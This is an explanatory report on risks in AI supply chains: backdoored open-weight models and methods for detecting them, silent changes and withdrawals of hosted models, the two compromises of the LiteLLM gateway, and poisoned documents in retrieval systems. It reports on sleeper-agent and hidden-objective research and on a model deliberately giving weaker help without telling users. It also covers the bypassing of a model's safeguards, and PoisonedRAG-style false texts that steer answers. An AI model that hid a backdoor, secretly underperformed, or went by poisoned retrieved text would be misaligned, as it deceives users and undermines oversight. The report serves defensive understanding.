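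Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That much extra training could weaken a backdoor, as it did in the German experiment, but *Sleeper Agents* gives reason not to rely on it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi's weights and that Cursor had published its training method in a paper.

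According to Luria, other examples besides Cursor include a legal model from the American company Harvey, which is based on Kimi, and an in-house model at Thomson Reuters, which descends from Qwen. A company that bans Chinese models by name could therefore still use one through an American supplier. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco, which found that country labels can hide a model's origins and the behaviour it inherited.

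### The case for open weights

Model weights are numbers in a file and cannot send data anywhere by themselves, so if Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, Alibaba does not receive Airbnb customers' messages. The House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The risk is greater for an agent with internet access, because a hidden trigger could cause it to send data out, although the company can restrict the agent's network connections.

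A company can also keep a downloaded model unchanged for as long as it likes, test it on its own tasks and continue using it if the developer changes the terms. Keeping the model unchanged also preserves any backdoor, but the company runs the same version it tested. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has defended the use of good open models wherever they come from, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models, but the technical argument does not depend on that.

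Customers of a closed model cannot inspect the model itself. If an American company's model had a backdoor, perhaps from poisoned web pages, outsiders could look for it only in the model's answers. But customers can sue the supplier, and the supplier can correct the model for everyone at once.

No one has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, whether Chinese or American. Attackers hid the attacks in malicious Hugging Face models in code or chat templates, and the biased code from DeepSeek and Qwen has a plausible innocent explanation. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor would be hard to find. But a developer who planted one in open weights could never withdraw the copies already downloaded, and a better detection method might expose it years later.

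### Searching for a backdoor

Hidden behaviour is easier to detect if the tester can look inside the model. Anthropic researchers showed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model with the secret aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and users of real open-weight models rarely get the training data.

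Some methods examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on these numbers to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with over 99% accuracy by a standard measure. The classifiers work as a monitor during use, because the pattern they detect appears only when the trigger is present. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and warned that backdoors arising in other ways might not leave such a clear pattern.

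*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner designed to find the trigger without knowing it in advance. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then checks whether any fragment causes unusual patterns of attention (the mechanism that determines which words a model takes into account) and unusually predictable answers. The scanner worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms.

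The detection method requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a closed model. It also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, such as a particular sentence. A backdoor that writes a different subtle flaw into each program would be harder to recognise, and an attacker would probably want that kind in a coding model.

There may also be a limit in principle to what scans can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can find. For some simple kinds of model, even a person with the weights could not find it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended this stronger result to neural networks that the developer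 has scrambled before release and, under further assumptions, to language models. Developers do not normally scramble open-weight models this way, but a clean scan can still rule out only known kinds of backdoor. The shop can limit the damage from other kinds by restricting what the model can do, for example by having ordinary code check every refund against the order before paying it.

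## Hosted models that change or are withdrawn

With its hosted model, the shop controls only the model name it puts in each request. A name with a date, such as "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17", refers to a snapshot, a version the provider promises not to change. A name without a date may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time, or it may be a fixed version, so developers have to check the documentation.

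Even a snapshot's name does not specify everything that affects an answer. The provider also chooses the hardware and software that run the model, and can add filters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a customer may not be told about, including further training, less precise weights and new standing instructions to the model.

The provider may therefore change the model without telling customers, run it badly because of a fault, retire it after giving notice, or withdraw it because a government orders it to.

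### Silent change

Churilov counted invented package names in an experiment in April 2026. The experiment used the alias "deepseek-chat" because DeepSeek's public service offers no fixed versions. The alias officially meant DeepSeek V3.2, but in the same period the service also returned the identifier of another model, deepseek-v4-flash. The model may have changed during the run or shortly afterwards, so some of the results for V3.2 may belong to its successor.

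The best-known measurements of drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time, come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it did about as well as a program that always gives the same answer. The prompt told the model to think step by step, which the March version did, in 638 characters on average, while the June version usually gave only its answer. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

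Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, and customers could choose either. Their results show what a customer using an alias may experience when the provider moves the alias from one version to the next. Yet people often cite the study as evidence of silent change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, describes a fall in the study's coding results as happening "without any version change".

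Later studies come closer to measuring unannounced changes to a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which can be pointed to a different version of the model. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

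Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for over four months. Language models calculate a probability for each token that could come next, and some providers return the highest of these values. The researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared the average over 24 samples with the average over the next 24 and flagged only unusually large differences.

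The researchers found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which would have had about six at the average rate across all providers. Dated snapshots may therefore be quite dependable at a provider that takes care to keep them fixed. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The weights are public, but a company that hosts them can still alter them or run them differently. A suspected change can also come from new chips or software, and users may not notice any difference in the answers. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

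A provider can also weaken a model only for certain requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document that the model would give less effective help with some advanced AI development, without telling the user. *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected customer could easily have mistaken a deliberately poor answer for an ordinary error.

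### Faulty service

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse while the model's name stayed the same. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

The routing bug grew worse on 29 August, when a routine change sent more short requests to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On Google's Vertex AI, which offers the same models, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. A customer with access through both companies could have avoided most of the problem by switching hosts and keeping the same model.

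Users complained from early August, but Anthropic said in its postmortem that the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

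A second series of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made three changes to Claude Code, the program around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. Another was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The weights had not changed, so a test of the model alone would not have found the problem, and customers who sent requests directly to the models were unaffected.

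### Retirement

Providers retire old models because keeping each one available takes computing capacity and staff time. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove a preview version of GPT-4.5 from its developer service, and did so three months later.

An abandoned package still installs if the company has kept a copy, but a retired hosted model returns only an error. Every snapshot has an end date, even if the provider has not announced it yet. Two months' notice may be plenty for the shop's assistant but very little for a medical product that needs a new safety review whenever its model changes.

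### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its most advanced model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check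 users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was no special danger, because every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product. The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, so the decision is hard to judge from outside.

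Pearl (2026) reports in *Expect Claude Fable 5 to Be Turned Back on* that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. A customer who had tested Fable 5 before the withdrawal would therefore have needed to test it again, even though its name was the same.

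Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order could particularly affect software that automatically adopts the newest model. It advised companies to check whether their aliases, routing rules or fallbacks still led to the suspended models.

The AI Daily Brief describes developers trying combinations of other models to get similar results at a reasonable price. Several open-weight coding models came out that week, and teams that already had a second supplier could keep working, according to *Fable 5 ban* (2026). Pearl notes that one person sued the US government over the loss of the model. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judges that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available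 for only three days. Few companies can have built much on it in that time, and the same order against a model in use for a year would probably have caused far more disruption.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic itself a supply-chain risk in a dispute separate from the June order, which was about who could use two models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions.

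The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

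The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. The concern has a technical basis, since the hidden restriction in Fable 5 was this kind of influence. But any company that hosts its own model has the same ability, so the ability alone does not make Anthropic a greater risk than its competitors.

### What the remedies cost

No single remedy deals with all four risks.

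| Remedy | Silent change | Faulty service | Retirement | Withdrawal by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | less likely | no help | no help | no help |
| Regression tests | can detect it | can detect it | help choose a successor | help choose a substitute |
| Second provider | alternative | alternative | alternative | alternative, unless the order covers it too |
| Open-weight model on own servers | avoids it | leaves only the company's own faults | avoids it | keeps working, though its use could become illegal |

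The easiest way to avoid unexpected changes in a hosted model is to use a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one. The customer then misses improvements until it moves to a newer version, and has to plan that move before the provider withdraws the old one.

Regression tests check whether something that used to work still does. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what they need from a model, test each kind of task separately, and adopt a new version only if it passes. For a coding assistant, the rules might require that over 95% of database tests pass, all structured data has the right format, and there are no security failures. Separate scores matter because a better average can hide a serious problem in one area. But a customer can refuse an update only while the old version is available. If the provider replaces it without notice, the tests can only detect problems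 after the change.

Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Login and database code stayed fairly stable, but structured data often changed. For instance, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, which could break a program that expects a particular format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change to the model, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

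Reliable tests need many more runs. If a model fails at a task one time in 20, five runs will all succeed 77% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a company may have hundreds of tasks to check. Hourly checks of one model with Chauvin and colleagues' method cost about 14 cents a year, against $332 for repeating a small knowledge test. The method doesn't show whether the answers have got worse, so it works best as a signal to run the full tests. It also requires the model's probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large model gateway, returned.

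A gateway makes it easy to send requests to a second provider, but the prompts may not work as well there. In the prime-number test, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by only 0.1. Models from different companies may differ even more. The shop would have to maintain and test two sets of prompts, and check whether its data promises to customers allow the switch. A shop in Germany with two American providers could also lose both to the same kind of export order.

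Gartner recommends deciding in advance which tasks can move to which model, instead of relying on the provider's automatic fallback. Some tasks may have to go back to people. The shop could let a weaker model answer questions about kettles while its staff handle refunds. Gartner also advises checking contracts, most of which were drafted without considering that a government might suspend a model.

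An open-weight fallback protects best if the company runs it on its own servers, since hosted copies also change. That means paying for powerful chips that may sit idle most of the time, and for people who can maintain the system. The company also has to decide whether it trusts the weights. Renting chips only in an emergency would be cheaper, but other companies might want them at the same time. Whichever fallback the company chooses, it should regularly send a small share of real questions to that fallback, because unused prompts and programs tend to stop working without anyone noticing.

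## The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

A company that wants to switch easily between model providers usually installs a model gateway, as the shop did. LiteLLM, developed by a company of the same name, is among the most popular. Attackers got malware into its official releases in March 2026 and again in October, after the company had rebuilt its release process.

### What a model gateway does

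Each model provider has its own request format and issues secret keys to its customers. LiteLLM lets developers call more than 100 models using OpenAI's format. When the shop's assistant sends a question, the gateway rewrites the request for the chosen provider, adds the key for that provider and forwards it. It then converts the answer back to OpenAI's format and records the cost. If a provider fails, the gateway can retry the request or send it to another provider.

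Developers can load LiteLLM as a package inside their own program, or run it as a proxy, a separate server that many programs share. The proxy stores the provider keys in a database, so a company doesn't have to copy them to every program and laptop. That is safer in everyday use, but an intruder who takes over the proxy gets the keys to every provider and can read the questions and answers that pass through.

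Even ordinary bugs in a gateway can expose credentials or raise bills. LiteLLM describes one from March 2026 that could write users' API keys into logs. Another, in July, stopped the reuse of earlier computation for people running Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. The answers stayed correct, but the customers who reported the bug were spending two to three times as much per day for the same work.

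Many companies also leave their LiteLLM gateways open, so an attacker can get in without tampering with a release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login.

### The attack through a security scanner

On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign then moved through npm, the internal code of Trivy's maker Aqua Security, and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM.

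LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own build pipeline. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three things that turned this into a disaster:

- LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline could pick up the compromised version without anyone choosing it.
- All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so a scanner could read secrets meant for the release step.
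- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries.

The attackers obtained the PyPI token this way (a stolen token was also used in the hijacked release of the coding tool Cline). At 10:39 UTC on 24 March they uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, and uploaded 1.82.8 soon after.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs the proxy, and version 1.82.8 also had a file called `litellm_init.pth`. The code in the proxy file ran only when a program loaded that file. Python reads `.pth` files when it starts, mainly to find packages, but it also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The malware in 1.82.8 therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the environment where it was installed, including pip and programs that never used LiteLLM.

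The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other servers, then encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. The attackers also tried to suppress the news. Proulx (2026) found that they used a hijacked GitHub account to close the public warning, and that they also made 70 of the company's private repositories public. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch.

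Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI. According to Willison (2026), McMahon used Claude to confirm the finding with a fresh download in an isolated container, and Claude also suggested the address to send the report to.

### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stops people from installing them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours, until roughly 13:38 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes.

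PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the registry, and two of its other numbers rule out LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes. PyPI received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so it had no report to act on at 40 minutes. It also counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, there would have been only 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every download was of the newest version. LiteLLM's post doesn't explain the basis for its shorter figure.

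PyPI's and Snyk's times differ by less than half an hour, perhaps because they counted from different uploads or recorded the quarantine differently. The safest period for users to check is the longer one in LiteLLM's advice, from 10:39 to 16:00, by which time PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages.

### Who was exposed in March

PyPI estimates from the same download count that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took whatever version was newest. Many of these were probably automated builds, which may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so the share of companies that do not pin could be quite different.

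Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers include it as a transitive dependency. Installing one of them that day could have brought in the malware if it didn't pin LiteLLM's version.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the proxy and everything it needs, were safe. LiteLLM builds the image from a file that lists exact versions of its dependencies, and did not use the compromised PyPI packages in it. A company that built its own image during the attack by running `pip install litellm` without specifying a version could have installed the malware.

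In August, the security company CloudSEK reconstructed which organisations could have been exposed and put their number at more than 2,500. Ofonagoro (2026) reports that the releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials, but the headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, leaves out "may have". CloudSEK's count does not show that the attackers received usable credentials from all of these organisations, let alone broke into them.

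### New defences after March

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned its build tools and introduced a new pipeline within days. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes separate environments for tests and security scans, a separate repository for releases, and signed Docker images. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a project specify which automated workflow may publish its package and gives each run a short-lived token. This leaves no permanent PyPI token for a compromised scanner to steal.

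These changes dealt with the causes of the March attack. The October attacker came in through a different system.

### An unrevoked key

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of what happened and corrects updates that LiteLLM posted during the investigation.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but they never revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had already copied it.

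The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker logged in to the platform with the master key and took this token. Two-factor authentication did not help, because the owner had already passed that check when GitHub issued the token.

The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to collect the secrets available there. These workflows captured the tokens of two engineers who had permission to maintain the code. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found such workflows from the same date. An alert for unexpected workflows might have given LiteLLM a week and a half to stop the attack.

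Next, the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. The release repository's rules required approvals that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and make the change.

Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Keeping the stricter rule would have made the attack harder to hide but might not have prevented it, since an organisation owner could have removed the rule.

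Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI version was frozen by 13:23. Removing the last Docker images took until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry.

### What the October version did

The new malware used the same startup trick as the malware in version 1.82.8. One of its files, `cook.pth`, contained only the line `import cook`, which loaded the credential stealer. Another file started a backdoor, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). Every hour the backdoor looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran code from that server.

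The stealer was well suited to a gateway because, if it found the address of a LiteLLM database, it copied the tables holding the provider keys. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박정환, 2026) lists the stealer's other targets, which included Hugging Face tokens and credentials for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor.

This time the compromise also affected Docker users. The compromised pipeline built the official images and moved the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` to the malicious release. Anyone who pulled one of these tags while it pointed to that release got malware, even if they had chosen `main-stable`. LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers was unaffected.

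Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). As 박정환 points out, this includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated builds, so it doesn't show how many machines were infected. The rate was about 480 downloads a minute, compared with 780 in March. It may have been lower because more people had pinned LiteLLM to a fixed version after the first attack, but LiteLLM's overall traffic may also have changed.

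Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

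### A valid signature on malicious code

The March versions came from outside LiteLLM's normal release process. If LiteLLM had already been using Trusted Publishing with attestations, a careful user could have noticed that these versions lacked the usual record of origin. PyPI recommends the system partly for this reason.

The malicious version would have passed that check in October. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. A provenance attestation naming LiteLLM's real release workflow would have been true, and the signature on the Docker image was genuine.

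A more detailed attestation might have exposed the attack. The workflow was LiteLLM's, but the code it built came from the attacker's repository. If the attestation had included that repository, and users had refused any release built from an unfamiliar source, 1.107.0 would have failed the check. But with the owner's token, the attacker could have put the malicious code in the normal repository. People could have spotted it more easily there, but the release would have passed the check.

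Users could also have compared the package with the public source code. Singh found that the line `data = "cook"` in the released source, which added the malicious files to the package, appears in no public commit. But the comparison would have been confusing, because the tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code labeled 1.108.0, and even LiteLLM's clean releases contained small edits missing from the repository. An automatic check for exact matches would have rejected the clean releases too, and users would probably have turned it off. The check is useful only if a project makes its normal releases match their public source.

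Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its release images with Sigstore certificates tied to the release workflow, as its *Docker Image Security Guide* explains, so there is no longer a permanent signing key to steal. But the certificate identifies the workflow in the repository that the attacker altered in October. Someone who altered that workflow on its main branch again could still produce a valid signature.

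Requiring two people to approve has a similar weakness, because the system counts accounts rather than people. The xz attacker could have supplied one of the two approvals, and the LiteLLM attacker had enough stolen tokens to supply both.

### What would have stopped the attacks

| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Users pin an earlier version | yes | yes |
| Users wait three days before updating | yes | yes |
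| Users check signatures or attestations | no, LiteLLM had not adopted them | no, they could be valid |
| LiteLLM pins its scanner | probably | not relevant |
| LiteLLM limits what tokens can do and who can reach them | yes | yes |
| LiteLLM revokes exposed credentials promptly | possibly | yes |

Pinning an exact version would have protected users even without hashes, because both attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged. To pin a Docker image, users have to name a specific version or, better, the image's digest, which is a hash of its contents. A tag such as `latest` does not pin the image. Users also have to pin transitive dependencies, or an agent framework can still install a new version of LiteLLM.

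Pinning does not help on the day a team decides to update. An age limit on new releases, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, covers that moment. In the Python tool uv, a three-day wait takes two lines of configuration:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI quarantined the malicious March versions of LiteLLM after about two and a half hours. Three days later, the same group attacked Telnyx, a telephone package, and PyPI quarantined those versions after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours. Even a one-day wait before installing new releases would have avoided all three. The limit works better here than against slopsquatting, because people notice malware almost immediately in a package with millions of weekly downloads.

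If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer users would notice an attack early. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, and some of them might have come days later. But security companies also scan new packages without using them in their products, and researchers at one of them, Upwind, were the first to report the October release. Waiting helps less against attacks that are harder to notice. The xz backdoor was public for about a month before Freund found it, so a three-day wait would not have protected anyone who installed it.

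Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default so that urgent repairs aren't delayed. This exception matters for LiteLLM. After the October attack, the company told users to stay on 1.106.2 or an earlier version for the time being, but it also planned to disclose a vulnerability on 27 October, six days later. A team that pinned 1.106.2 and never updated would have avoided the malware but kept a vulnerability that attackers could read about.

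Users could do nothing about LiteLLM's credentials. In March, even a token that could publish only LiteLLM would have been dangerous, because publishing LiteLLM was what the attackers wanted to do. Keeping the token out of the Trivy scanner's environment, or having no permanent token, would have been better protection. Replacing every credential Trivy could have read might also have worked if LiteLLM had done it before 24 March.

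In October, narrower permissions would have made a larger difference. The agents needed only to propose changes to certain repositories. With a token limited to that, an intruder could have opened pull requests but not switched off the protection on the release repository. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route of attack entirely, with almost no effort.

Having fewer dependencies is sometimes the simplest protection. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from the French AI company Mistral, along with infected versions of more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of through the package.

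### What was specific to AI

Most of this could have happened to a library unrelated to AI. Neither attack involved prompt injection or a manipulated model. Unpinned build tools, passwords in public files and tokens with too many permissions have caused trouble for years. The established advice was good, and LiteLLM had followed much of it by October.

AI did affect what the attackers could gain. A gateway holds keys to services that charge by use, so a thief can run expensive models, or sell access to them, while the victim pays. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Wiz said the attempts on Amazon accounts fitted that pattern, and Wang reports that inside LiteLLM's own systems the attacker looked mainly for keys to model providers. Stolen cloud accounts were already valuable, but thieves now have a ready use for almost any account that can reach a good model.

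Malware in a gateway could also copy customers' questions or change a model's answers before they reach the application. The October backdoor could in principle have done this, because it could download and run any code, but neither attacker is known to have done so. The published analyses describe stolen credentials and remote access, without any sign of altered answers.

The attackers also got in partly through AI agents. LiteLLM had connected an experimental agent platform to GitHub and, for convenience, given it the same access as the person with the most permissions in the organisation. Developers have made the same mistake with ordinary automation, but it is harder to decide in advance which permissions an agent needs when it can take on almost any task. Like the shop's coding agent, the platform would not have appeared in a bill of materials.

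## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM needed stolen credentials to change what its users installed. Changing what an AI assistant tells people can be much easier, because many assistants look up answers in documents that outsiders can write or edit.

### How retrieval works

The shop's assistant finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To build the index, a program splits each document into chunks of perhaps a hundred words and stores each chunk with its vector, the list of numbers the embedding model produces for it.

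When a customer asks a question, the program compares the question's vector with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here q is the question's vector and d is a chunk's. The dot product q · d multiplies each number in q by the matching number in d and adds the results, while |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the texts are closer in meaning.

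In practice, vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "How long do I have to return a kettle?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the index holds three short documents. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two vectors is their dot product.

| Document | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 | 0.94 |
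| Kettle manual | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Job advertisement | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0 |

If the program keeps the best two, the model receives the returns policy and the kettle manual along with the question.

Suppose someone adds a text that repeats the question and claims that customers can return kettles for ten years. If its vector is (0.8, 0.6), its similarity is 0.96, so it ranks first and pushes out the manual. The model then has to choose between the real policy and the false one. A second text like it would push out the real policy as well.

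### Why documents count as dependencies

In this example, the shop's code, packages and model have not changed, so nothing triggers its tests, yet the assistant behaves differently. Any source of documents can change the program in this way, and each has its own suppliers. Manufacturers write the manuals, the shop's staff write the policies, and customers write the support tickets. Anyone who can open a ticket can put text into the index.

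Anyone can also add text to a mailbox by sending an email. Qi and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is an assistant connected to companies' data. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

Unlike training-data poisoning, this attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the poisoned text usually ends the problem. Agents with long-term memory are an exception. Chu warns that a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later.

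### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker needs only a few texts to make a retrieval system give a false answer. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts that meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the system finds the text when somebody asks the question. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to give the false answer.

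Each poisoned text has one part for each condition. The first part is the question, which makes the text very similar to what the user will ask. GPT-4 writes the second part, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the passage reports that Tim Cook of Apple has taken the job.

The researchers inserted five such texts per question into three large collections and asked 100 questions about each. The table shows the results when Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions.

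| Collection | Clean texts | Correct answers without the attack | False answers with the attack |
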